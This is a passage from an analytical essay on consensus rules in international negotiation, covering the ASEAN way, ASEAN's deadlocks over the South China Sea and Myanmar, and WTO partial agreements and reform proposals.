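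Refusing consent can also protect what states have already agreed, as it protected the European Court of Justice's powers from Britain and its allies in the 1990s. The Dubai decision likewise remains in force whether or not later conferences repeat it. Stela Herschmann of Brazil's Observatório do Clima, a network of campaign groups, was glad the pact failed because she thought it would have allowed for carbon capture and been a step back.

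This protection has limits. A weaker decision in 2026 would not have repealed the Dubai text, though governments could have cited it as the newer understanding. Adopting no text carries a similar risk if conference after conference fails to mention fossil fuels. The lack of a text also disadvantaged countries with other priorities, since the pact contained provisions to increase adaptation finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that a proposed $120 billion target was left undecided.

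So the refusal in Antalya left the floor unchanged, but it may still affect the next negotiation. The EU had given way in Paris over binding targets and in Belém over the roadmap, so a presidency could reasonably expect it to accept a weak text again. Ethiopia, which will host COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027, can't count on either the EU or the oil exporters giving way. If both sides now prefer no text to the other's text, a more credible EU threat to refuse will only make a second failure more likely.

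## Where the ASEAN way came from and how it works

At COP31 in Antalya, ministers rejected the draft pact in front of the whole conference. ASEAN's members try to resolve or drop disputes before that stage. Their practice, known as the ASEAN way, combines informal consultation, consensus and non-interference in members' internal affairs. Yukawa notes in *Analyzing the Institutional and Normative Architecture of ASEAN* that no official ASEAN agreement uses the name and that scholars have never settled on one definition.

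### Consultation before consensus

Indonesian diplomats explain the practice with the words *musyawarah*, meaning consultation, and *mufakat*, the consensus that consultation should produce. Acharya (1997), in *Multilateralism*, quotes former Indonesian foreign minister Mochtar Kusumaatmadja as saying that in musyawarah people negotiate "not as between opponents but as between friends and brothers". Acharya also quotes the Malaysian scholar J.N. Mak, who describes the aim as combining the most acceptable parts of every member's view.

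The WTO tests for consensus at the end of a negotiation, while musyawarah is the consultation that takes place before that point. ASEAN officials and ministers settle their differences in private so that nobody needs to object at the formal meeting. If they cannot agree, they usually set the subject aside. A formal objection at the WTO is an ordinary use of a member's rights, but in ASEAN it would mean that the consultation had failed and would embarrass everyone involved.

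Mufakat can also be looser than the WTO's rule. In November 1994 the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes several ASEAN members, met in Bogor, Indonesia. Indonesia proposed free trade across the region by 2020, but Malaysia refused to accept a binding date. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, replied that consensus meant finding "what seems to have broad support", and that one member's objection need not stop the others if they respected its basic interests. Malaysia had little to lose, since it already planned to meet the date and had just cut tariffs on more than 2,600 items. Patricia Espinosa made a similar argument against Bolivia in Cancún in 2010, but Bolivia thought its basic interests were at stake, and Alatas's version of consensus does not settle who decides whether they are.

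### From confrontation to a charter

Between 1963 and 1966 Indonesia fought a low-level war, which it called *Konfrontasi* (confrontation), against the new federation of Malaysia. The Philippines claimed the Malaysian state of Sabah, and Singapore left the federation in 1965 on bad terms. In August 1967 these four governments and Thailand founded ASEAN. Indonesia was the largest member and had just been attacking Malaysia, so the smaller members had good reason to want an organisation that Indonesia could not dominate.

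In its founding Bangkok Declaration, ASEAN (1967) promised cooperation "in the spirit of equality and partnership" but gave no rule for making decisions. The founders set up a yearly meeting of foreign ministers, a standing committee chaired by the host country's minister, and a secretariat in each capital. They also pledged to protect their countries from "external interference in any form or manifestation", by which they mainly meant interference by outside powers.

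In the *Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (1976), the five governments then in ASEAN promised not to interfere in one another's internal affairs and not to threaten or use force. The treaty gives each government a veto over how the group handles its disputes, though it does not mention consensus. A High Council of ministers may recommend mediation or another way to settle a dispute, but only if every party agrees to involve it. Indonesia and Malaysia later took a dispute over two islands to the International Court of Justice rather than the council.

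Consensus became an official ASEAN rule only with the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). Article 20 makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making but doesn't define either word. If members cannot reach consensus, the summit of heads of state or government "may decide how a specific decision can be made". Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the summit.

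The leaders could in theory use this power to hold a vote. But they would first have to agree to do so, presumably by consensus, and a government that expected to lose could refuse. A government accused of a serious breach also takes part in the summit. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether or how consensus applies when the leaders themselves disagree. The Charter lists no penalties for a breach, and every member must ratify any amendment.

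### Village custom or protection for new states

Many accounts trace musyawarah and mufakat to Indonesian villages. *Consensus and Democracy in Indonesia* (Kawamura 2011) describes them as a traditional decision-making rule that Indonesians still use in rural assemblies and in the national parliament. In 1995 Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, called them traditional Southeast Asian values.

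An Indonesian custom does not explain why Thailand and the Philippines accepted the same rule, or why Vietnam did when it joined in 1995, though it might explain how Indonesian diplomats like to negotiate. Governments elsewhere adopted similar rules without that custom. Yukawa notes that the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), founded in 1975, decided mostly by consensus and told its members to stay out of one another's affairs.

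Haacke (2003), in *ASEAN's diplomatic and security culture*, instead explains the practice by the history of the states that built it. According to Acharya's review of the book, Haacke argues that leaders wanted respect and sovereignty for their countries and needed to reconcile Indonesia with Malaysia and Malaysia with the Philippines. Acharya agrees that governments make and remake such norms rather than inheriting them unchanged. The founders turned to non-interference because they had lived through colonial rule and feared intervention by the superpowers.

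The early members were also insecure at home. Most had several large ethnic groups, and Yukawa argues that domestic rebellions threatened them far more than their neighbours' armies did. A promise of non-interference meant that neighbours would not arm the rebels or criticise how the government fought them. Consensus protected that promise because no majority could vote to weaken it.

Yukawa also questions how old the tradition is. Yukawa surveyed the opening and closing statements at ASEAN foreign ministers' meetings and found the phrase "ASEAN way" once in 1974, once in 1989, then frequently from 1994. Officials used it to resist Western demands to put pressure on Myanmar, and later to resist fellow members who wanted to discuss one another's domestic problems. Yukawa concludes that the phrase came out of disagreements among members and was never a symbol of their unity.

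The survey dates only the phrase, and the practice is older. Acharya took Mochtar's remark about friends and brothers from a 1982 book. FPCI, an Indonesian foreign policy group, also says members had developed a habit of consultation before they signed the 1976 treaty. The vocabulary and some of the manners probably came from village custom, while leaders had a reason to want a veto because their states were new and insecure.

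### What the chair does

The ASEAN chair passes to a different member each year, in alphabetical order of the countries' English names. That country's representatives preside over the leaders' summits, the foreign ministers' council and the committee of ambassadors in Jakarta, among other bodies. A WTO chair usually runs one set of talks, but the ASEAN chair can follow a subject from the first draft to the summit during its year.

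The chair's diplomats circulate drafts and ask the other governments, often one at a time, what they could accept. Senior officials then go through the text, and foreign ministers take up whatever is still unresolved. Ministers and leaders also hold "retreats", closed meetings where they can talk without prepared speeches. If a government shows reluctance at any of these stages, the chair can change the wording or drop the subject before anyone has refused in public.

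Diplomats value consensus largely because it helps states save face. *Saving the states' face*, an ethnography of the ASEAN secretariat and the diplomats around it in Jakarta, finds that their daily work revolves around protecting the dignity of each state and its representatives. The members are very unequal in size and wealth, and the diplomats help one another act as though the states were equals. An open objection or a lost vote would make that harder.

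Even so, the members sometimes cannot agree on a common text. Ministers issue a joint communiqué in all their names, so any of them can refuse a sentence in it. The chair can instead issue a chair's statement, in its own name, that summarises what the leaders or ministers discussed. Other governments usually see a draft and press for changes, but the chair can report that "some" members raised a concern without asking the rest to share it. The meeting then produces a document that is closer to taking note of a view than to adopting it, and a government that disliked part of the discussion has not endorsed it.

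These statements can still be useful. The political scientist Hung Pham studied ASEAN agreements from 1967 to 2022. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond the ASEAN Way*, Pham reports that topics prominent in the chair's summit statements are far more likely to become the subject of formal agreements. Leaders may be setting priorities that their officials then carry out, or they may prefer to talk about topics on which their officials are already close to a deal.

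### What stays off the agenda

According to Haacke, one of ASEAN's principles is not to mediate disputes between two of its members. Acharya says members routinely keep contentious issues off the agenda of formal meetings, avoiding conflicts rather than resolving them. They have taken the same approach with outsiders. In 1995 ASEAN proposed "conflict resolution" as a future task for the ASEAN Regional Forum, where its members discuss security with outside powers. China objected, and the phrase became "elaboration of approaches to conflicts".

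In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", which would let members openly discuss a neighbour's domestic affairs when these caused problems for the region, as the currency crisis and the smoke from forest fires had recently done. The Philippines supported him, but the other members rejected the idea as contrary to ASEAN's traditions. All the members settled on a milder formula, "enhanced interaction".

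ASEAN members negotiate over some domestic subjects despite the principle of non-interference. During the Charter negotiations, Indonesia and Thailand wanted a human rights commission that could enforce its decisions, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam resisted. The members agreed on a commission with limited powers, as Underdal's law would predict. Pham considers the compromise a success because it kept the dispute from blocking the Charter and left room to strengthen the commission later.

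Members also adopted an agreement on cross-border smoke in 2002. Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, could let the agreement go ahead without being bound by it, and did not ratify it until 2014. Pham blames the delay more on domestic opposition from the palm oil and forestry industries than on ASEAN's lack of an enforcement body. The smoke in 2015 was linked to more than 100,000 premature deaths.

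### The case for the ASEAN way

Defenders of the ASEAN way point first to peace among its members. The five founders had serious quarrels in the 1960s but have not fought a war with one another since. FPCI credits the 1976 treaty with creating a "no-war regime" among its signatories. Regular consultation plausibly helped, because ministers who already knew one another could deal with a dispute privately before either side had taken a public position.

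The defenders' second example is Cambodia, where Vietnam invaded in 1978 and installed a new government. ASEAN's members disagreed about how great a threat Vietnam was, but they opposed the invasion together for over a decade and pressed for a political settlement, which came in 1991. This diplomacy did much to build ASEAN's reputation. It also showed how far members put sovereignty before a government's conduct, since they campaigned for the ousted Khmer Rouge to keep Cambodia's UN seat even though it had killed well over a million people.

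Vietnam joined ASEAN only four years after the settlement. Admission requires consensus, so every existing member had to accept its former adversary. Timor-Leste, which Indonesia occupied until 1999, applied in 2011 and became the newest member in October 2025. Fulcrum warns that its admission widens the range of interests that members must reconcile.

Pham adds that members have signed hundreds of agreements, mostly on trade, transport and governance, which is evidence against the idea that consensus paralyses them. In a study of more than 200 of these agreements, Pham and Robert Thomson found that governments gave themselves more freedom over how to carry out the technically complex ones. This freedom makes it easier to agree, but leads members to carry out the agreements unevenly.

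Sceptics accept much of this record but explain it differently. Acharya attributes ASEAN's unity to a shared fear of communism, the long Cambodian conflict and close personal ties among leaders. Yates writes in *ASEAN as the Regional Conductor* that the great powers provided the region's security, while ASEAN later took on diplomatic leadership. If the American military presence deterred major wars, ASEAN's members may have had peace whatever rules they used.

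Yukawa's comparison with West Africa suggests another cause. ECOWAS members also avoided wars with one another under similar rules until the end of the 1980s. Then the Liberian state collapsed, about 750,000 refugees fled to three neighbouring countries, and weapons spread across the borders. ECOWAS sent troops to Liberia in 1990 and largely gave up non-interference. Most ASEAN governments, by contrast, had grown stronger as their economies grew, so they could leave one another alone. Yukawa concludes that the ASEAN way lasted because member states were stable, and that its rules were not the main reason for ASEAN's success.

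This comparison weakens the claim that ASEAN's rules are special more than the claim that they help. Both organisations kept the peace among their members while using these rules, so the rules may have contributed in both. Two regions are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of state strength or outside powers.

Yukawa's statement that ASEAN members had never had a serious military conflict is also out of date. Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the 1976 treaty, fought along their border in July 2025. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, hosted the ceasefire talks as that year's ASEAN chair, a role the Charter gives the chair in a crisis. But President Trump had threatened to halt trade talks with both countries unless they stopped fighting, so the ceasefire is weak evidence for the ASEAN way. The fighting resumed in December.

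## ASEAN's deadlocks over the South China Sea and Myanmar

ASEAN's foreign ministers issued a joint communiqué after each of their first 44 annual meetings. After the 45th, in Phnom Penh in July 2012, they issued none because they could not agree on one paragraph about the South China Sea. They have faced a harder problem since February 2021, when Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. Myanmar is a member, so the generals could claim a veto over ASEAN's response.

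### One paragraph in Phnom Penh

China claims nearly all of the South China Sea. Its claims overlap with the exclusive economic zones of Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026). A state has the sole right to the fish, oil and gas in its zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast. Governments also dispute who owns many of the islands and reefs. The other ASEAN members have no claims there, and some depend heavily on Chinese trade and investment.

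In April 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships began a standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. China's state offshore oil company then invited bids for nine oil and gas blocks inside Vietnam's exclusive economic zone. Cambodia chaired ASEAN that year, and its foreign minister, Hor Namhong, asked his colleagues from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to draft the communiqué. Paragraph 16 of their 132-paragraph draft mentioned the situation at the shoal and in coastal states' exclusive economic zones.

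*ASEAN’S Code of Conduct in the South China Sea* (Thayer, 2012) reproduces much of a leaked record of the closed meeting on 9 July. The ministers spoke in turn, with Hor Namhong last.

| Position on including the recent incidents | Ministers |
|---|---|
| Wanted them in the communiqué | Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Offered compromise wording | Indonesia |
| Could support the statement, but would follow the chair | Brunei |
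| Called for calm or dialogue without taking a clear position | Thailand, Laos, Myanmar |
| Opposed | Cambodia |

Hor Namhong announced that there was no consensus. He argued that ASEAN had no reason to name the shoal, since it had never named the two main disputed island groups, the Spratlys and the Paracels, in its talks with China. "We are not a tribunal," he told the others, adding that if they could not agree, "there should be no text at all". Vietnam's minister, Pham Binh Minh, answered that every year's communiqué had a paragraph on the South China Sea and that this one had to cover new developments.

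The ministers nearly agreed on neutral wording. Indonesia had suggested "affected shoal", and Malaysia then proposed "disputed area". The Philippine foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, objected that Scarborough Shoal was not one of the disputed areas, presumably because his government considers the shoal clearly Philippine. Indonesia accepted Malaysia's wording, and Hor Namhong then said he could also support it.

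Later in the week the Philippines and Vietnam seem to have made some concessions. Thailand's top foreign ministry official, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, said Cambodia had rejected a compromise among the other nine members, according to TODAY's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012). USNI News (2012) reports that Indonesia and Singapore had brokered the compromise, and that Hor Namhong refused it and abruptly left the meeting.

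The participants blamed one another in the Philippine press. In *What happened in Phnom Penh?*, Basilio (2012), a Philippine official who attended the meeting, says that most members supported mentioning the shoal and that the chair rejected every draft that mentioned it. Cambodia's ambassador in Manila replied in a letter, *Communiqué only through full consensus* (Hos, 2012). He said that eight of the ten members had accepted everything except paragraph 16, that the Philippines and Vietnam had tried to impose their national disputes on everyone else, and that del Rosario had called the mention of the shoal non-negotiable.

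The leaked record supports parts of both accounts. Del Rosario objected to a wording that Cambodia then said it could support, but in the record only Hor Namhong spoke against naming the incidents. Cambodia may still have had some support. *China Reveals Its Hand on ASEAN in Phnom Penh*, published by the American research institute CSIS, mentions reports that two other governments backed Cambodia.

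Cambodia's Hor Namhong was also presiding, so he could declare that there was no consensus, a power that an ordinary objector lacks. Patricia Espinosa had used the same power in Cancún to declare that there was one. In an interview published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*MFA Press Release*, 2012), the country's foreign minister, K. Shanmugam, said there had been a consensus among a majority, and that a chair's role was then to forge a complete one. He also regretted losing more than a hundred paragraphs on other subjects, including human rights and the development gap between members.

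A week later, after Indonesia's foreign minister had toured the region's capitals, the ministers agreed on six principles for the South China Sea. The principles did not mention the incidents that had caused the quarrel, as Inquirer's *Late Asean statement comes up short* (2012) noted. Hos points out that they resembled what Cambodia had offered all along.

### A withdrawn statement and an unmentioned ruling

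In June 2016 ASEAN's foreign ministers met their Chinese counterpart in Yuxi, China. Malaysia's foreign ministry gave reporters a statement in ASEAN's name that expressed serious concern about events in the South China Sea. A few hours later the ministry withdrew it, saying the statement needed urgent amendments. ASEAN never issued an amended version, and several members published their own views instead.

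The following month an international tribunal ruled, in a case the Philippines had brought, that China's sweeping claims had no basis in international law. China rejected the ruling. When ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Vientiane about two weeks later, Cambodia opposed any mention of it. The Philippines, whose new president wanted better relations with China, dropped its request to include the ruling so that the ministers could agree on a communiqué, which they had failed to do in Phnom Penh in 2012. The communiqué they issued had several paragraphs on the South China Sea but did not mention the ruling.

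### Thirty years of talks on a code

ASEAN's main project for the South China Sea is a code of conduct, which would limit what governments may do there while they still disagree about ownership. In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, and the Philippines then asked for a code. ASEAN and China exchanged drafts in 2000. According to Thayer, they disagreed about the area the code would cover, building on reefs and islands, military activity near the Spratlys, and whether states could arrest fishermen in disputed waters. In 2002 they settled for a non-binding declaration in which they promised to work towards a code "on the basis of consensus". China and every ASEAN member can therefore veto the code.

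Even the guidelines for carrying out that declaration took six years. Under ASEAN's 2005 draft, its members would consult one another before meeting China. China objected because it wanted to deal with each claimant separately, and the two sides went through 21 more drafts. In 2011 ASEAN gave way on prior consultation, and the two sides adopted the rest of its 2005 draft unchanged.

ASEAN members also removed much of the substance from their own proposal before negotiating with China. In January 2012 the Philippines circulated a ten-article code. By July the other members had cut four articles, including one on a jointly managed area. They had also removed the principle of respect for freedom of navigation. The foreign ministers approved this shorter version on the same day they argued over paragraph 16.

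The Philippines promised to finish the code during its year as chair in 2026. At the Manila summit that November, its foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, said that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the draft. They had not settled whether the code would be legally binding. Collin Koh, a Singaporean analyst quoted by AsiaOne, said that ASEAN's members also disagreed among themselves over the area it should cover. The question of area was already open in 2000, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how close the talks are to ending. Singapore will take over the talks in 2027.

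### The Five-Point Consensus

In April 2021, less than three months after the coup in Myanmar, ASEAN's leaders invited the head of the junta, General Min Aung Hlaing, to a special meeting in Jakarta. They agreed on a plan with him in the room. Millenas (2026), in *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar’s return to summit*, lists its five points:

1. All parties would stop the violence immediately.
2. All parties would begin a constructive dialogue.
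3. An ASEAN special envoy would mediate.
4. ASEAN's disaster relief agency, the AHA Centre, would provide humanitarian aid.
5. The envoy would visit Myanmar and meet everyone concerned.

Within days the junta said it would consider these "suggestions" once the country was stable. The violence grew into a civil war that has killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million, according to UN estimates in CP24's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026). In October 2026 a UN investigator accused the government of deliberately attacking civilians to terrorise them into submission.

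There has been little progress on the political points either. In their October 2025 review, the leaders still hoped to build enough trust to convene a national dialogue (ASEAN, 2025). Envoys have visited Myanmar, but the first, Brunei's Erywan Yusof, put off his trip in 2021 because the junta would not let him meet the deposed leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. The envoy changes every year with the chair, so each one has to build new contacts.

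ASEAN has done the most on humanitarian aid, which was also the point that required the least from the army. The AHA Centre has moved from emergency relief to what a chair's statement in May 2026 called its "life-sustaining" phase (ASEAN, 2026). But the centre coordinates with the authorities in Myanmar, who are a party to the war. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders asked for aid to reach displaced people directly, and across borders where necessary, which suggests that some of them were not getting it.

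Min Aung Hlaing accepted the five points, or at least did not stop the others from adopting them, and then largely ignored them. He risked little by accepting them because the plan had no deadlines or penalties. Governments often defend consensus by arguing that states are more likely to carry out what they have accepted, but acceptance did little to secure compliance here.

### How ASEAN kept a member's leader out

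After the junta refused the envoy's request, the foreign ministers held an emergency meeting on 15 October 2021. Myanmar's minister attended and objected to excluding Min Aung Hlaing from the upcoming summit. Brunei, the chair, nevertheless announced that there was no consensus for a political representative of Myanmar to attend, and that ASEAN would invite a non-political one. Myanmar protested that this decision also lacked consensus.

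Members' leaders normally attend ASEAN summits. If excluding a leader requires consensus, that leader's government can block the exclusion. Brunei reversed this by treating Min Aung Hlaing's attendance as needing consensus, so any government that opposed it could keep him out. WTO members use a similar reversal for rulings in trade disputes, but they wrote it into a treaty. ASEAN has no such rule, and Brunei relied on the other members' willingness to accept its announcement as chair.

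Myanmar said there was no consensus for excluding its leader, and by the WTO's definition of consensus it was right. Brunei could answer that ASEAN had not agreed on who represented Myanmar, because opponents of the coup had formed a rival government that also asked to attend. According to Fulcrum, ASEAN had never before excluded a member's political representatives or disregarded a member's objections. Members had ignored earlier coups in the region.

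The exclusion later became the status quo, so the consensus rule now protects it. Lazaro said in January 2026 that the decision "can only be changed by consensus", and Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore have stood by it. At first the junta left its seat empty rather than send an official, but at the Manila summit Han Win Aung, a director-general from its foreign ministry, sat with ten national delegations.

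Myanmar also lost its turn to chair ASEAN and host its meetings in 2026. ASEAN's leaders passed the role to the Philippines because of the war in Myanmar (ABC News, *Southeast Asian leaders denounce violence in Myanmar*, 2026). In October 2025 they decided that the chair would continue in alphabetical order after the Philippines until they decided otherwise. Under that order, Myanmar would have to wait until 2036.

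### An election without recognition

In their October 2025 review, the leaders also insisted that an end to violence and an inclusive dialogue "must precede" the elections the junta planned for that December. The junta held them anyway. In January the foreign ministers "took note" of the elections, Thai PBS World reported, and warned that voting could not replace peace and dialogue. Governments had also "taken note" of the Copenhagen Accord.

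Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026. A month later, a spokesman for the Philippine chair said members had not reached a consensus on whether to recognise the election, according to GMA News' *No ASEAN consensus yet on recognition of recent Myanmar polls* (2026). Without a common position, each government could deal with him as it liked. Thailand, which shares a long border with Myanmar, led the effort to restore normal relations.

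Timor-Leste took a much harder line. Early in 2026 its judicial authorities opened proceedings against Myanmar's military leaders over alleged crimes against the Chin minority, after a Chin human rights group filed a complaint. Myanmar responded by ordering Timor-Leste's senior diplomat to leave. By investigating another member's leaders, Timor-Leste clearly broke with ASEAN's principle of non-interference and made a common position even harder to reach.

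In July the other foreign ministers met Myanmar's in Bangkok for informal talks. They then considered three changes, according to DVB's *ASEAN eyes long-term Special Envoy and new benchmarks* (2026): an envoy who would serve for several years, benchmarks for progress, and a unit in the ASEAN secretariat to support the envoy. The leaders had asked officials nine months earlier to study a longer-term envoy. The ministers passed the proposals back to senior officials to work out the details before the November summit.

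A week before that summit, Thailand called for ASEAN to let Myanmar's foreign minister back into its meetings. Lazaro answered that there was "no easing" of ASEAN's approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global powers converge on Manila as ASEAN summit kicks off* (2026). On 15 November the leaders kept the exclusion but promised a "calibrated engagement", a phrase that The New Indian Express' *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026) traces to Thailand. They said ASEAN "may consider" gradually restoring Myanmar's full representation if it made "sustained and concrete progress" on the five points.

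Both camps got something from this wording. Supporters of the exclusion kept it, with no end date. Thailand got its phrase and a sentence encouraging individual members to approach Myanmar themselves, in consultation with the chair. That sentence may matter more than the rest, because the exclusion will put less pressure on Min Aung Hlaing if neighbouring governments receive him one by one. The leaders did not say what would count as enough progress. The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, asked them, as he had in May, "What more can we do for Myanmar?"

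### Whether the consensus rule was to blame

The consensus rule alone cannot explain the failure in Phnom Penh, since ministers had agreed on 44 communiqués under it. By 2012, the conflict at sea had made it harder to find words that suited both the claimants and the members that wanted to stay out of it. Cambodia also held the chair, and China was pressing ASEAN to keep quiet. TODAY reports that China warned governments that week to avoid mentioning the disputes.

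Pacific Forum (2019), an American research institute, blames the deadlock on China's effort to defend its claims in the South China Sea. It notes that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had never endorsed those claims, but considers him more sensitive to Chinese demands than any other ASEAN leader. A Cambodian official called the accusation of Chinese pressure unfair. Cambodia had its own reasons to protect its relationship with China, a major donor, so it might have acted the same way without being asked.

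Consensus made any outside pressure more effective. Defeating paragraph 16 in a majority vote would have required five of the ten governments to oppose it, but under consensus China needed only one. Because members' interests differed, there was a government China could hope to influence, and the rule let that government block the paragraph alone. The three usual explanations for ASEAN's deadlocks (the rule, members' differing interests and outside pressure) are therefore hard to separate in this case.

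ASEAN's members would probably have passed the paragraph if they had voted on it. Basilio names five governments that supported the Philippines, which would have made six of ten, and Brunei had said it could support the statement. ASEAN would then have issued the communiqué, including its paragraphs on other subjects. But the text would not have required China to do anything, and a divided vote would have made the disagreement among members public. A majority could also have mentioned the 2016 ruling, which might have given it more political weight, but the ruling was already binding on China, which ignored it.

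Majority voting could have given ASEAN a stronger opening position in the code of conduct negotiations, perhaps closer to the Philippine draft of 2012, but China would still have had to agree to any code. A vote might even have helped China, which could have offered the outvoted members separate deals.

The members found a way round the veto on Myanmar, but the army kept fighting. Myanmar's government has had support from China, India and Russia, and Trump's administration has held secret talks with it, according to CP24. A majority could have voted for sanctions, but these would have done little damage without Thailand's cooperation at the border. The generals had more to lose from dialogue, which might have led to their losing power, than from missing summits.

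Majority voting could have let Min Aung Hlaing return to ASEAN summits sooner. CP24 reports that several other members have joined Thailand in stepping up contacts with Myanmar. If all eleven members could vote, Thailand and Myanmar would need four more governments to end his exclusion. Under consensus, they also have to persuade Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore.

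## Partial agreements, fallback votes and duties to justify an objection

ASEAN's members kept Myanmar's leader out of their summits without changing any rule, but this worked only because the other governments accepted the chair's announcement. Governments that want a more dependable way to keep one member from blocking a decision can go ahead without that member, require it to justify its objection, or vote once attempts at consensus have failed.

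### Going ahead without the objectors

In December 1996, at the WTO's conference in Singapore, 29 governments agreed to abolish import duties on computers, semiconductors and other information technology. Their Information Technology Agreement would take effect only if governments accounting for about 90 per cent of world trade in these goods joined by April 1997, and enough governments did.

The participants did not need anyone else's consent. Each wrote the lower duties into its own schedule, the list of maximum duties it has promised other WTO members, and a member may always lower its own maximum. But the most-favoured-nation rule generally requires a member to charge all other members the same duty, so exporters in countries that had kept their own duties also benefited. The participants could tolerate this because outsiders accounted for so little of the trade. India joined the original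 agreement but stayed out when others extended it to about 200 more products in 2015, and it could not block the extension.

Governments have since used schedules for regulatory promises as well as tariffs. Marceau and Teo (2026), in *The World Trade Organization Belongs to the Future*, give the example of a group of members that agreed on how to regulate service providers. India challenged how Australia entered its promises in its schedule, and lost the arbitration in 2024. Marceau and Teo think the same method might work for investment and e-commerce. The method suits promises that do not harm members outside the group, because those members can resist a change that takes away benefits they already have.

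Some partial agreements help only those who join. After the Appellate Body stopped working, the European Union and other members set up an interim arrangement for appeals in 2020. Participants promise to use arbitrators for appeals in disputes with one another, which the existing dispute rules allow. Marceau and Teo count 60 participants. Outsiders cannot free-ride on the arrangement, but it does not bind them either. The United States has not joined, so the losing side in any dispute with it can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

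The participants in a new e-commerce agreement have met more resistance. In February and December 2025 they asked the General Council to add it to the list of plurilateral agreements, and both times they failed to get consensus, according to Naidu. At Yaoundé in March 2026, 66 members decided to go ahead anyway. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that the agreement will take effect once 45 of them have formally accepted it. Participants then may not charge duties on electronic transmissions, which will replace part of the moratorium that lapsed at the same conference. The United States, Brazil and India are not participants.

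India cannot veto the e-commerce agreement itself, because states may make treaties with willing partners whatever the WTO decides, but it can veto much of what the WTO could do for the agreement. The participants are using WTO facilities under interim arrangements, and Naidu questions whether WTO bodies have the authority to provide those facilities. To use the WTO's dispute system, participants would need an amendment to the dispute rules, which requires a consensus of all members.

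ASEAN's version is called "ASEAN minus X", where X stands for the members that are not ready. In 2003 the members amended their agreement on services to let two or more of them open their markets to one another first. Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter now allows such formulas for carrying out economic commitments, but only "where there is a consensus to do so". The formula helps when a government wants more time and does not mind others going first, but a determined objector can block its use. It does not apply to political questions such as the South China Sea or Myanmar.

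### When free riding defeats a partial agreement

The earlier example of ten equal countries shows how much a group of them can achieve without the rest. Each country can make an emissions cut that costs it 10 and benefits every country, including itself, by 3.

| Countries that cut | Net gain for each of them | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | none outside |

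A group of three countries would lose by acting without the others, so at least four have to take part. Each of the four will stay if it expects the agreement to collapse without it. But a fifth country would gain 5 by joining, compared with 12 by staying out. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the ten countries together gain 80 instead of the 200 they could have had.

The group could delay the agreement until all ten had joined. No country would then be tempted to stay out, because it would gain nothing, but each of the ten would again have a veto. The Information Technology Agreement's 90 per cent threshold was a compromise between these two problems. It worked because a few dozen governments accounted for most of the trade and because cheaper computers helped the countries that cut their duties.

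Fossil fuels are a harder case. Brazil promised a roadmap for moving away from them, separate from the COP's decisions, and Colombia and the Netherlands called a conference on the subject for April 2026 in Santa Marta, Colombia. No oil exporter could veto either. But if the participating countries produced less oil, the higher price would give others a reason to produce more. If they bought less, the price would fall and others could afford to burn more. Participants could discourage this by taxing imports from countries that do not act, but many developing countries already object to the EU's carbon charge on imports.

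Bringing such work back into the UN talks exposes it to a veto again. The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* expressed hope that the roadmap might develop outside the formal process and return with more support. The first draft of the COP31 cover decision welcomed Brazil's roadmap, but Russia and the Arab Group rejected the draft. According to Chatterjee and Kung, a developing-country negotiator told the presidency that it could issue its own declaration, but that a formal decision should contain only what everyone accepted.

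A partial agreement can therefore succeed without the objectors if the participants gain enough from one another's actions or can keep the benefits to themselves. It fails when outsiders can share the benefits and also undo the participants' progress, as an objector that causes much of the problem can.

### Making objectors give reasons

In 2024 several WTO members, led by Singapore, proposed "responsible consensus", which would keep the veto but make it harder to use. In the version Marceau and Teo describe, a member that blocks a consensus would have to give reasons that concern the decision itself. Under such a rule, India could not have held up the customs agreement in 2014 to get better terms for its food stocks.

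Naidu sorted the reform papers that members had submitted by mid-2026 into four groups, according to what they would do to the consensus rule. Several governments have papers in more than one group.

| What the proposals would do | Who supports this | What it would need legally |
|---|---|---|
| Change how members use consensus, for example through written reasons, mediation or abstention | Australia, the EU, the UK, China, Switzerland and, on tools for breaking deadlocks, the African Group | An understanding among members or new rules of procedure |
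| Apply a lighter test to procedural decisions | Australia, the EU | A disputed reinterpretation by three quarters of members, or an amendment that every member accepts |
| Make it easier to add plurilateral agreements to the treaty | Argentina, the United States, the UK, the EU | An amendment that every member accepts |
| Keep the existing text | The African Group, the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group, the least developed countries, India, Congo and, in part, Paraguay | Nothing |

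The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026) blames the WTO's paralysis on "equating consensus with unanimity". It suggests letting members abstain or opt out, and "raising the political cost of blocking decisions". The EU also wants to stop members from using consensus to block agendas. In an informal paper, Switzerland proposed that members agree not to block decisions that neither affect their interests nor require them to do anything.

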